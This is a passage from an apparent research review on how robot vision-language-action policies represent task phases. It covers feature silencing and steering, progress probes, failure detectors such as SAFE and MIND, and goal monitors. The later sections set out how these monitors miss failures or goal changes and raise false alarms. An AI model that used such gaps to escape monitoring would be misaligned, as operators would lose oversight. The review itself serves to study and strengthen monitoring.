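| π0.5, vision-language part | about 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

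In OpenVLA, the features that changed at events mattered much more than those that were most active. The size of the edit doesn't easily explain this, because silencing a more active feature removes more, yet silencing the most active features lowered performance by only about four points. The features ranked highest by change and those ranked highest by activity overlapped by only 5%.

The effect may depend on removing the feature completely. In a separate test on 20 tasks with newly trained SAEs, weakening the selected feature by 40% left OpenVLA's success rate at 72.5%, compared with 72.0% without the edit.

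In π0.5's action expert, by contrast, removing the top features from any scored ranking almost always made the task fail, so ranking by events added nothing. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity to edits, not as evidence that the features are specific to events. Nearly half of the event-aligned features were also among the most active, so the size of their activations may explain much of the damage.

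### When a feature fires and when it matters

A feature that fires at an event may also matter in other phases. Suppose a feature's activation is 5 throughout the approach and transport, and 7 during the grasp. The event score reflects only the rise of 2. But silencing the feature for the whole episode also removes the 5 during the approach, so the robot may fail before it reaches the object.

If the feature were active only during the grasp, the whole-episode edit would already be a timed intervention, because the edit's size is proportional to the feature's activation, z. Researchers could check this by reporting how active each selected feature is away from its events. The ranking doesn't require features to be inactive there, and averaging over dozens of events makes it unlikely that the top features are specific to a single phase.

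Another experiment supports this caution. For each of 30 events from the longer LIBERO-10 tasks, Jin and colleagues suppressed the highest-scoring feature in the task that contained the event and in a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In the action expert, where they used a weaker edit, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9. They suggest that many of these features take part in reaching, grasping or releasing across tasks.

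A feature may also respond to something that usually accompanies an event rather than to the event itself. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the task phase could be decoded from the action expert of the MolmoBot policy. When the researchers froze the arm mid-reach, the decoded phase shifted towards "grasp", and the policy issued more commands to close the gripper. The policy's estimate of the phase apparently depended on motion, so a pause registered as the start of a grasp. Robots often slow down where their paths bend, so some features that score highly at keyframes may respond to slowing down rather than to the event.

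Conversely, a quantity may still matter after its feature stops varying, because another feature may encode it. In MolmoBot's vision-language part, the direction that encoded distance to the target beyond 15 cm was nearly perpendicular to the one that encoded it within 15 cm (cosine 0.04). Erasing 32 directions for long distances reduced the R² of a long-distance probe from 0.84 to almost zero, while a short-distance probe still reached 0.71. A researcher who followed only the long-distance direction would see it stop varying near the object and might conclude that the policy no longer tracked distance, when the information had moved to another direction, as in the toy policy. The erasure tested only what probes could read, so it doesn't show when either direction guides the arm.

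### Silencing a feature for part of an episode

Jin and colleagues tested timing more directly in a smaller experiment on the last layer of π0.5's action expert. They used three tasks from each of the four LIBERO groups and one event-aligned feature per task. For each task, they used 15 starting scenes in which the unedited policy had succeeded, and they set the windows from those successful episodes. The table shows success rates for all twelve tasks combined and for three individual tasks.

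| Feature silenced, and when | All tasks | One Spatial task | One Goal task | One LIBERO-10 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, last 10 steps | 83.9% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Selected, last 30 steps | 71.1% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Selected, 30 steps earlier in the episode | 58.3% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Selected, whole episode | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, last 30 steps | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |

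Even a ten-step edit, half a second of robot time, caused some failures. Timing mattered a lot within individual tasks. In the Spatial task, only the edit in the earlier window made the task fail, while in the Goal task the edit in the later window did more harm.

It is less clear that early suppression is generally worse. Early suppression did more harm than suppression during the last 30 steps in six tasks, less in two, and the same in four. The average difference of 12.8 points has a standard error of about 10 points across tasks, so it could easily disappear in another set of tasks.

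The two windows also differed in edit size as well as timing. The earlier edit was larger because the researchers placed that window where the feature was most active. They silenced a random feature only in the last 30 steps, so it's unknown how much harm a random edit would have done earlier. In one LIBERO-10 task, success was only 26.7% even when the random feature was silenced, so the 13.3% after silencing the selected feature in the same window is weak evidence about that feature.

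The windows didn't follow the phases of the task either. Two were measured back from completion, and the third's position depended only on activity. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of an edit can depend on its timing, but not that the policy uses a feature during the grasp or transport.

Whole-episode suppression reduced success to zero in ten tasks and had no effect in the other two. In the LIBERO-10 task in the table, suppressing the feature during either 30-step window did no harm, but suppressing it throughout made every episode fail. The policy may need the feature outside those windows, or it may tolerate a brief loss at any time. After a short window, the policy runs undisturbed and can correct its mistakes, whereas whole-episode suppression leaves no undisturbed steps in which to do so.

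### Steering features that people labelled by hand

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, chose features by eye. They looked for short bursts of activity that coincided with a visible event in one episode, then checked whether the same feature fired at similar events elsewhere. In the vision-language part of π0.5, they found features with a clear place in the task:

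- **Pre-grasp alignment:** active when the gripper is above the object, before the grasp.
- **Grasp and placement:** active twice when the task involves one object and four times when it involves two.
- **Transport:** active between the grasp and the placement, and increasingly so as the object nears its goal.

All of these fired in more than 99% of episodes. However, a method that relies on repeated bursts can overlook a feature that belongs to a single phase. One feature fired only in the first 20 steps, in 73% of episodes, and seemed to reflect the arm's starting position. The classifier that Swann and colleagues trained labelled it as memorised from particular episodes, partly because it fired just once per episode.

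The labels were tested by adding a feature's direction to the activations at full strength from step 10 until the end of the episode. With the alignment feature, the robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. With the transport feature, the robot skipped the grasp and moved straight to the goal. Each effect appeared in three tasks.

These results fit the labels well, but they show what a feature does when researchers force it on, possibly in the wrong phase. An experimenter would have to silence the transport feature during transport to find out whether the policy needs it then. The robot may hover because the policy needs the alignment feature to switch off before it can grasp, or because the constant push prevents the arm from descending. Removing the push once the robot is hovering would help to separate these explanations. If the robot then grasped the object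 normally, the edit would have only delayed the grasp.

Jin and colleagues found that silencing single features in the same part of π0.5 hardly changed its success rate. This seems to contradict the results above, but adding a direction can push the activations far beyond their usual range, while silencing removes only what is already there. Adding a feature's direction can thus redirect the robot even if the policy doesn't depend on that feature. Swann and colleagues also report that many features with clean, meaningful activity had limited or unpredictable effects when steered, so a feature's activity pattern is a reason to test it but can't replace the test.

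### Deciding during the episode when to steer

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that constant activation edits often make the robot fail its task because they don't adjust to what the robot is doing. It proposes adjusting the strength of the edit at each step according to the remaining error. For example, if the goal is to lift the arm to a chosen height, the error is the chosen height minus the current height.

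It may also be best to act before the phase in which the effect should appear. Buurmeijer and colleagues required a robot to lift an object by at least 20 cm, or by no more than 10 cm, while transporting it. They included a 4 cm margin so that the correction would begin early enough.

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) uses a feature's own history to decide when to steer. The method tracks how each feature rises and falls over 24 successful and failed episodes of a task. For every three consecutive activations, and every three spaced two steps apart, it records only the order of the values, so 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2, 5, 9 both count as a steady rise. It then chooses the feature whose patterns differ most between successes and failures.

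During a new episode, two checks control the steering. The support gate opens when the history so far is informative enough to compare with the earlier episodes. The failure gate opens when that history looks more like the failures than the successes. Only when both gates are open, the method adds the feature's direction at the strength that should make the history look most like a success.

This raised π0.5's average success from 69.0% to 77.7% on nine two-armed tasks in the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. On a real robot, it raised success from 31.1% to 52.2%, with 90 trials per condition. Zhou and colleagues compared rules for when to steer on eight tasks from another benchmark, VLABench.

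| When steering could occur | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 23.6% |
| Without either gate | 22.4% |
| Only after 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| Only after 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| With the failure gate only | 23.1% |
| With the support gate only | 29.9% |
| With both gates | 36.1% |

Each figure comes from 1,600 episodes, so differences of one or two points could be chance. Steering without gates or after a fixed delay made no clear difference, but steering with both gates raised success by 12.5 points, which is strong evidence that an edit needs to be selective to be useful.

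The benefit of gated steering is weaker evidence about task phases, because the gates determine which episodes receive any steering as well as when it happens within an episode. Some of the benefit may come from leaving successful episodes alone. To isolate timing, an experimenter could record how much steering each episode receives and apply the same amount at shuffled times in a matching episode. If success fell, the timing within the episode would matter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled experiment to separate the effect of the phase from that of the robot's state at that moment.

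### Replacing the predicted future in the first three queries

Some policies predict future camera images along with their actions, so researchers can ask when the robot depends on those predictions. *EWAM* (2026), from Yinwang Intelligent Technology, describes one such policy. When the researchers blocked the action-producing part from reading the predicted images in layers 10 to 19, the success rate fell from 92.8% to 3.6%. But the network may have failed because it lost an input it was trained to use, regardless of what that input contained.

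The researchers therefore tried replacing the predictions instead of removing them. They recorded the activations for the predicted images during a successful episode and injected them into the first three queries of another episode of the same task. The current image, the instruction and the robot's state still came from the episode being run. Across five tasks, success fell from 25 of 25 episodes to 4 of 25.

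One task shows that a brief edit can have either a temporary or a lasting effect. The robot had to adjust a bottle, using its right arm if the opening faced left and its left arm if the opening faced right. The recorded episode used the right arm. After the injection, the robot began with the right arm in all five episodes.

In the two episodes where the right arm was correct, the first grasp missed because the bottle was in a different place. Once the injection stopped, the robot found the bottle again and succeeded on its second attempt. In the other three episodes, the robot started with the wrong arm and never recovered. The injection lasted for three queries in every episode, so its duration can't explain why the robot recovered in only some of them. The arm's new position plausibly led the policy to keep using that arm, much as a robot close to an object tends to ignore a new instruction.

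The choice of arm is good evidence that the content of the prediction mattered, because disruption alone would probably not produce the recorded choice every time. The test is also more informative about timing than the cross-task injections by Grant and colleagues, which continued at every step. But *EWAM* reports no matching injection later in the episode. Replacing the predictions for three queries during transport might have as much effect, or none. The evidence therefore shows that an early change can decide the outcome, but doesn't establish that the policy relies on its predictions mainly at the start.

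### What else can make an edit look phase-dependent

A lasting edit can move the robot into states it rarely meets in normal operation. A late failure may then result from the arm's unusual position, even if the feature no longer matters. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) used a design that can separate these causes. It compared a normal policy with one that received no information about the arm's own state. Both policies restarted from exact simulator states saved just before or at the grasp in the second policy's failed episodes. The normal policy succeeded in 94.4% of restarts from before the grasp and 91.7% of those from the grasp. The policy without arm information succeeded in only 5.6%. The normal policy could usually recover from these positions, so the missing information caused most of the later failures.

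The same method would work for features. An experimenter could silence a feature during the approach, save the state at the grasp, and continue from there twice, once with the feature restored and once with it still silent. A second pair of runs could start at the same point in an undisturbed episode, one with the feature active and one with it silenced. If the robot fails in both runs from the disturbed state but succeeds in both from the undisturbed one, the damage happened during the approach. If it fails only in the runs where the feature is silent, the policy still depends on the feature from the grasp onward.

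Late edits have the opposite problem, because they leave less time for harm to build up. Suppose silencing a feature makes the gripper drift by 1 mm per step, and the task fails if the gripper is more than 2 cm off at the end. Silencing it for the last 10 steps causes 1 cm of drift and the robot succeeds, while silencing it for the last 30 causes 3 cm and the robot fails. The edit has the same effect at every step, but someone comparing only success rates might conclude that the feature matters only in the longer window.

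Measuring the gripper's path over a fixed number of steps after each edit begins would avoid this. It would also reveal effects that don't lead to failure. In OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues compared paths from episodes in which the robot succeeded both with and without the edit. Silencing event-aligned features moved the gripper an average of 4.5 cm from its original path, compared with 1.8 cm for random features.

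Finally, a feature can be redundant in a particular phase, just as an input can. The vision-language part of π0.5 may contain such features. Editing single features there hardly affected success, but silencing 16 random features together at the first layer reduced success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%. This doesn't prove redundancy, because a larger edit also disrupts the network more.

The SAE can create redundancy by splitting one direction into several correlated features. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs from different random starting points, at most two of the top five event-aligned features matched between any two SAEs. A null result for one feature in one phase may therefore reflect how that SAE divided up the activations. A better test of whether the policy depends on the information in that phase would be to silence groups of related features during the phase and compare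 the effect with that of silencing random groups that change the activations by the same amount.

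## Monitoring progress, failure and goals during a task

A monitor reads a policy's activations while the robot works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Because it only reads the activations, it can use information that doesn't affect the policy's actions. But it has to be accurate at each reading, and a probe that is accurate on average over an episode may fail in the phase where an operator needs it.

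### A probe for task progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained linear probes to read how much of a task π0.5 still had ahead of it. They used a version of the policy fine-tuned on ten VLABench tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate. Their measure of progress is the share of the episode that remains:

τ = 1 − t/T

Here t is the current step and T is the length of the demonstration, so τ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They distinguish three things that "the policy represents progress" could mean:

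- **Weak decodability:** a probe predicts progress accurately on new examples of the kind it was trained on.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe stays accurate when researchers change an input that progress depends on, such as the instruction.
- **Steerability:** pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes the robot's actions as a real change in progress would.

At the first layer of the language model, the probe reached an R² of 0.95, so progress was weakly decodable. The researchers then changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" without changing the images or the arm's position. An arm that has almost delivered the pear has made no progress with the apple, so the reading should have jumped back towards 1, but it hardly changed.

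The first layers may be too early in the network to show an effect of the instruction. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes to respond to the instruction at every layer, the response was close to zero in layers 0 to 4 and appeared around layers 5 and 6. They therefore retrained the probe at layer 10 and added examples with swapped instructions, which they labelled τ = 1. They also trained it to separate its readings for the two instructions at the same step by a margin that grew as the original task advanced. The new probe's reading stayed near 1 under the wrong instruction and followed progress under the right one. Its R² was only 0.33, partly because progress is harder to read at layer 10 and partly because the label τ = 1 is a rough guess.

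The retrained probe's training data included swapped instructions, so its results don't show that it can handle other changes. Putting the pear back on the table halfway through the task would be a better test.

The policy also ignored the new instruction. In all ten episodes of the fruit task, the robot kept reaching for the original fruit. When the researchers instead swapped the positions of two fruits, it grasped the named one in only 3 of 18 episodes. The first probe, which ignored the instruction, therefore better predicted what the robot would do next, while the retrained probe showed whether this matched the instruction. An operator would want both readings, because a disagreement between them means the robot is doing the wrong task.

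The researchers steered the first-layer activations far enough to advance the probe's progress reading by 0.2, but the readings at later layers stayed the same, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. They tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength, so the policy may still use progress in a form that this edit did not change.

### An alarm for stalled progress

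An alarm can work with a signal that doesn't steer the robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's reading τ̂ with the progress expected from the clock:

V(t) = τ̂(t) − (1 − t/E)

E is the average length of a normal episode of the task. Suppose E is 100 steps and the arm gets stuck at step 30, when the reading is 0.70. By step 60, the reading is still 0.70 but the expected value has fallen to 0.40, so V, the difference between them, has risen to 0.30. The alarm sounds when V exceeds a threshold. The method needs no examples of failure, but it does require knowing how long each task usually takes.

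The researchers tested the alarm on six tasks by corrupting the camera images with noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (chance is 0.5). The two trained detectors are versions of *SAFE* (2025), which learns from labelled normal and disturbed episodes. The methods in the last two rows measure how unusual the activations are.

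| Detector | New tasks, single queries | New tasks, whole episodes | New corruptions, single queries | New corruptions, whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.960 |
| Trained detector, without memory | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| Trained detector, with memory | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.641 | 0.857 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.859 | 0.719 | – | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.796 | 0.778 | – | – |

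The progress alarm did best on kinds of corruption that the trained detectors had not seen, but the trained detector without memory did better on new tasks.

It is unclear how much of this performance comes from the activations. If the probe always gave 0.5, V would equal t/E − 0.5 and rise at every step, so its highest value in an episode would depend only on how long the episode lasted. Disturbed robots often fail and run on until the time limit, so even this probe could separate whole episodes quite well. A simple timer would have settled the question, but the comparison does not include one.

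The corruption also changes the activations directly. A blurred image might stall the probe's reading even if the robot were still making progress. For single queries, the alarm's AUROC was 0.994 with blur but only 0.750 with colour shifts, so its performance depends heavily on the type of corruption. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replaying a successful episode's movements on the robot while the policy receives blurred images. If the reading still stalled, the alarm would be detecting the blur rather than a lack of progress.

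### When a probe for something else reads progress

Most variables that change during a task are correlated with progress. For example, the gripper gets closer to the object, then holds it, then approaches the plate. A probe for any of these variables can score well when evaluated over whole episodes by detecting only how far the task has progressed.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on OpenVLA's activations during LIBERO-Spatial tasks. One set of labels marks the object the robot should move towards, which could be read as its current goal, and accuracy on these labels was above 90% at most layers. The plate is the destination in all ten tasks, so the bowl's label is true until the grasp and the plate's label is true after it. A probe that detected only whether the gripper held the bowl would get the plate label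 right almost every time. The result therefore shows that the phase is decodable, but not that the probe can distinguish one goal from another.

The control is to test the probe within a single phase, though plain accuracy can still mislead there. Suppose a concept is true in 10% of steps before the grasp and 90% of steps after it. A probe that detects only the phase predicts "false" before the grasp and "true" after it, and is right 90% of the time in each phase. Its AUROC within each phase is 0.5, because it gives every step in a phase the same score.

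Progress also varies within a phase, so for a quantity such as distance it is better to compare different episodes at the same point in the task. This is easier for goals, because two episodes can both be halfway through the approach but have different targets. The arm's position may still differ depending on the target, so the experimenter should also swap the objects' positions between episodes.

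A stronger test makes the concept occur at an unusual time. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a probe that detected contact between the gripper and the target with 91.3% accuracy in ordinary episodes of the MolmoBot policy. The researchers then teleported the object in the simulator so that it touched the gripper early or slipped out of it. The probe still detected contact well above chance, so it had not been relying on task progress alone.

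Failure prediction has the same problem. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, blacked out part of the camera image, which cut OpenVLA's success on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe to recognise the last steps before a failure. Among steps from failed episodes, it reached an AUROC of 0.972. But these last steps tend to come late in an episode, and if every failed episode ended at the same time limit, elapsed time alone would rank the steps perfectly. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may be detecting progress. Their training and test runs also shared tasks, starting scenes and a random seed. On failures caused by a shifted camera image, which were not in the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

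### How early failure detectors warn

*SAFE* feeds the policy's last-layer activations into a small network that outputs a failure score. Training requires only the outcome of each episode, not the moment when it went wrong. The version without memory adds a number between 0 and 1 to the score at every step. With a fixed threshold of 10, a failing episode that adds 0.5 per step would be flagged after 20 steps, but a healthy one that adds 0.1 per step would also be flagged after 100.

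*SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that changes over time. It applies conformal prediction to the scores of successful episodes to set the threshold, so that at most a chosen share of new successful episodes should ever cross it. This guarantee assumes that the new episodes resemble the old ones. On tasks the detector hadn't seen, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen share in three of five settings.

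LIBERO ends an episode at success, so a detector could identify every failure just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers scored LIBERO episodes only up to the length of the shortest one for each task. Their detector's AUROC on unseen tasks averaged 0.78 across four simulated settings, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real robot, it was only 0.64 on unseen tasks, but 0.87 on tasks the detector had been trained on.

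To measure how early the alarm came, a person watched recordings of failed episodes and marked when they would have intervened. *SAFE* often raised the alarm before that point. For π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, it flagged 40% of the failures on LIBERO after the first step, when nothing can have gone wrong yet. The detector probably recognised tasks or starting scenes in which this policy often fails. That is useful for deciding whether to start, but it isn't evidence that the activations reflected a mistake.

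*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a failure monitor built from SAE features. It uses only features that matched a predefined concept, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", at least 90% of the time they fired. For each feature, MIND records whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these values, and MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

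The monitor benefits from history even though OpenVLA itself keeps none. Removing the history lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.81 on LIBERO-Object and from 0.92 to 0.79 on LIBERO-Goal. A closed gripper is normal while the robot is carrying an object but not if it never grasped one, and a single frame may not show the difference.

For π0.5, the researchers displaced and rotated objects in four LIBERO tasks until about 30% of attempts failed. They then tested the monitor on 77 failures and 88 successes.

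| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Median delay after the failure began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | 99% | 3% | 10 steps |
| All activations | 95% | 6% | 25 steps |
| Timer | – | – | 158 steps |

The timer raises an alarm once an episode has lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones. MIND raised its alarm more than seven seconds earlier, so it did much more than measure time. Its alarm still came half a second after the failure began. The delay after the actual mistake may be longer, because a failure counts as starting when the robot last drops the object or when it misses a stage that 90% of successful episodes had reached by then. For example, if the gripper closes on nothing at step 30, the failure might not count as starting until step 50.

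Results were weaker under harder conditions. On two tasks with another policy, LingBot-VLA, the researchers scored only the opening frames so that episode length gave no advantage. The AUROC was 0.72 on the first task and 0.58 on the second, where most failures came after those frames. On two real-robot tasks it was 0.70 and 0.60, and both results could plausibly be due to chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings showed little of each failure. Training the monitor on more attempts did not raise the AUROC.

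Named features let the monitor describe a failure as well as detect it. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. But the reported failure type was correct for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

Feature names are also a poor guide to how an edit would change the robot's movement. In π0.5, one feature reliably predicted movement in the +x direction, but forcing it to stay on reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. An operator who turned it on to correct the arm toward +x would have moved the arm the wrong way.

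Counting false alarms per step makes them easy to underestimate. Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs. Warnings were active in only 2.6% of normal steps, but normal episodes averaged 3.32 separate warnings, enough that an operator would soon stop paying attention to them.

### When internal progress runs ahead of the arm

Choi and Lee (2026), in *Self-Supervised Critical Phase Detection for VLA Refinement*, propose training two predictors of task progress and comparing their estimates. One uses π0.5's activations and the other uses the arm's joint readings. Progress runs from 0 to 1, so if the first predictor gives 0.85 and the second gives 0.70, the gap is 0.15. They interpret a large positive gap as "premature commitment", in which the policy moves on to the next step even though, for example, the gripper has closed on nothing.

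This is weaker evidence than the results for *SAFE* and MIND. The preprint shows two example episodes, and the main experiments are still in progress. The threshold is the 95th percentile of gaps in successful demonstrations, so about 5% of the steps in those demonstrations would also count as critical. Choi and Lee prove that a lasting gap leads to failure, but the proof assumes that the demonstrations define success. A robot that succeeded by an unusual route could also show a gap.

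The freezing experiment on MolmoBot supports the basic idea. Stopping the arm during a reach made the policy close the gripper more often. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that stopping it during placement made the policy open the gripper more often. A wrong reading alone could not explain these changes in commands, which show that the policy had moved ahead.

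An anonymous version of the preprint, also titled *Self-Supervised Critical Phase Detection for VLA Refinement* (2026), defines critical phases differently. It calls a step critical if a small change to the action would change the outcome, whether or not failure is likely. Successful episodes therefore include critical steps too. In an early demonstration, a failure detector triggered corrections that rescued some runs but made others fail that would have succeeded. A mistimed alarm can therefore do harm if the robot acts on it automatically.

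### Reading an agent's goal in the middle of a task

None of these monitors identifies the robot's goal, so a failure detector may raise no alarm while a robot competently carries out the wrong task. We know of no study that detects a change of goal from a robot policy's activations, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from simpler agents and language models.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer network that learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals in a grid world. Although the training data did not label the subgoals, linear probes recovered the current one, with accuracy jumping from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. After long training, accuracy fell again near the output, so a monitor at the last layer would have missed part of the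 signal. An accuracy of 50% is far too low for an alarm, and if some subgoals usually come before others, part of that accuracy may reflect progress through the task rather than the subgoal itself.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, on a navigation task with four possible moves. A two-layer probe predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted the next five moves in the right order 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because agents often continue in a straight line. If an agent repeats its previous move 60% of the time, guessing the same direction for all five moves would be right in about 3% of cases.

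The best time to read the activations in this experiment also depended on how many moves were being predicted. Activations recorded after the model's written reasoning were better for predicting up to four moves, while those recorded before it were better for five or more. A monitor may therefore have to read the next action and a distant plan at different moments, even within a single decision. But predicting moves is not the same as identifying the goal behind them.

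*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) casts doubt on whether researchers can find goals inside networks. In its experiment, a classifier received the weights of up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, and could not identify which task each network had learned. The paper argues that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. This is a good argument against a universal goal detector, but monitoring one policy is easier because researchers can record its activations while it pursues known goals.

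*Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) trained a decoder to identify which of eight possible goals a simulated agent had. It trained the decoder on some episodes and tested it at successive moments in others. At one choice point, it also paired each decoded goal with the action the agent selected at that moment. A robot study could do the same and then change the goal halfway through, which would show whether the decoded goal changes before, with or after the movement.

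### Two readings in the toy policy

The toy policy shows why a goal monitor must account for the phase. A monitor that reads the goal from a is always right during preparation but can't detect the goal during the movement, when the goal is in b and a is always 0. This failure may be hard to notice, because a probe with a small constant error of +0.1 will output the goal +1 during every movement and be right half the time.

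Suppose the goal changes from +1 to −1 during the movement. If the policy prepares again, as monkeys' motor cortex seems to do after a late target jump, a encodes the new goal while b still drives the hand towards the old one. A probe on b detects the change only when the hand turns around. A probe on a detects it earlier, although it cannot identify the goal the hand is currently moving towards.

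The monitor needs a different threshold in each phase to use this warning. Suppose a has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. During the movement, a is normally near 0, so the monitor could raise an alarm whenever a is above 0.6 or below −0.6. It would detect the new goal on about 98% of the steps when a contains it, and raise false alarms on 0.27% of the other steps. During preparation, a is normally +1 or −1, so the same rule would raise an alarm almost constantly.

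With a false alarm rate of 0.27% per step, and noise that is independent from step to step, about 23% of movements lasting 97 steps would contain at least one false alarm. Requiring two consecutive steps above the threshold reduces this to less than 0.1%, but the monitor then misses any new goal that stays in a for only one step. Preparation can be very short, as it was in the monkeys that intercepted moving targets.

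If the policy changes b without first preparing in a, a monitor has no advance warning to detect. A VLA without memory may leave equally little time, because it computes the new goal and the new actions in the same query. A monitor could still prevent the movement, but only if the robot waited for the monitor's output before executing the chunk.

### Design rules for a goal monitor

Researchers have tested training a separate probe for each phase when decoding distance, but not when decoding goals. In MolmoBot, separate probes for near and far distances were more accurate than a single probe for the whole range, with average errors of about 1.3 cm and 3.6 cm. The directions of the near and far probes had a cosine near zero, partly because of noise, since two copies of the same probe trained on different halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.23. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry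 in Vision-Language-Action Models* therefore also tested simulated activations that encoded distance along a single direction. The near and far probes then had a cosine above 0.9, so the method doesn't produce perpendicular directions by itself.

*A monitor should use a separate threshold for each phase*, though this rule is only inferred. *SAFE* uses a threshold that changes with time, but its main results don't show how much this improves on a fixed one. Time is also an imperfect substitute for phase, because a slow robot may still be approaching the object when the monitor switches to the transport threshold. A monitor could instead switch thresholds when it detects an event such as contact. Whatever the threshold, researchers should report false alarms per episode.

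*Operators should check the goal before the robot commits to an object.* This rule is also inferred, but the evidence about when commitment happens is good. In the Causeway experiments on a real arm, a new instruction was three times as likely to succeed halfway through the approach as just before the grasp. Checking early in the approach therefore leaves more time to redirect the robot. The check should compare the decoded goal with the object the arm is approaching. In the pear experiment, the policy contained information about the new instruction but still reached for the old fruit, so an operator who decoded only the instruction would have wrongly believed the robot was following it.

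*Preparatory directions are worth monitoring during the movement as well as before it.* Ames and colleagues observed renewed activity in these directions when monkeys corrected a reach, which supports this approach in motor cortex. None of these studies used that activity as a warning signal, and applying the approach to robots is only an inference. It works only if a policy has separate preparatory activity. Researchers could test this by changing a robot's goal at random times during a movement and checking whether a probe trained on pre-movement activity detects the new goal before the arm changes course.

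### What silence proves

A silent alarm is reassuring only if the alarm would probably have sounded had something been wrong. Suppose the goal changes in 2% of movements, and the monitor detects 90% of these changes and sounds falsely in 5% of normal movements. If it stays silent, the probability that the goal has changed is

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

The monitor's silence has reduced the probability that the goal has changed by a factor of about ten. Now suppose the monitor cannot detect goal changes during the movement and sounds 5% of the time whether or not the goal has changed. If it stays silent, the probability is still 2%, so the operator has learned nothing.

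An average detection rate can hide differences between phases. A monitor that detects 90% of goal changes during preparation and 5% during movement has an average rate of 47.5% if the changes are equally common in both phases. Researchers would have to introduce goal changes in every phase and report the detection rate for each. They would also need a fair number of trials, because a monitor that detects all 20 introduced changes could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

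The absence of an alarm also doesn't rule out goals that the monitor wasn't trained to recognise. A probe trained on ten LIBERO instructions has to choose among those ten, so if the robot pursues an eleventh goal, the probe may output the instructed one with high confidence.
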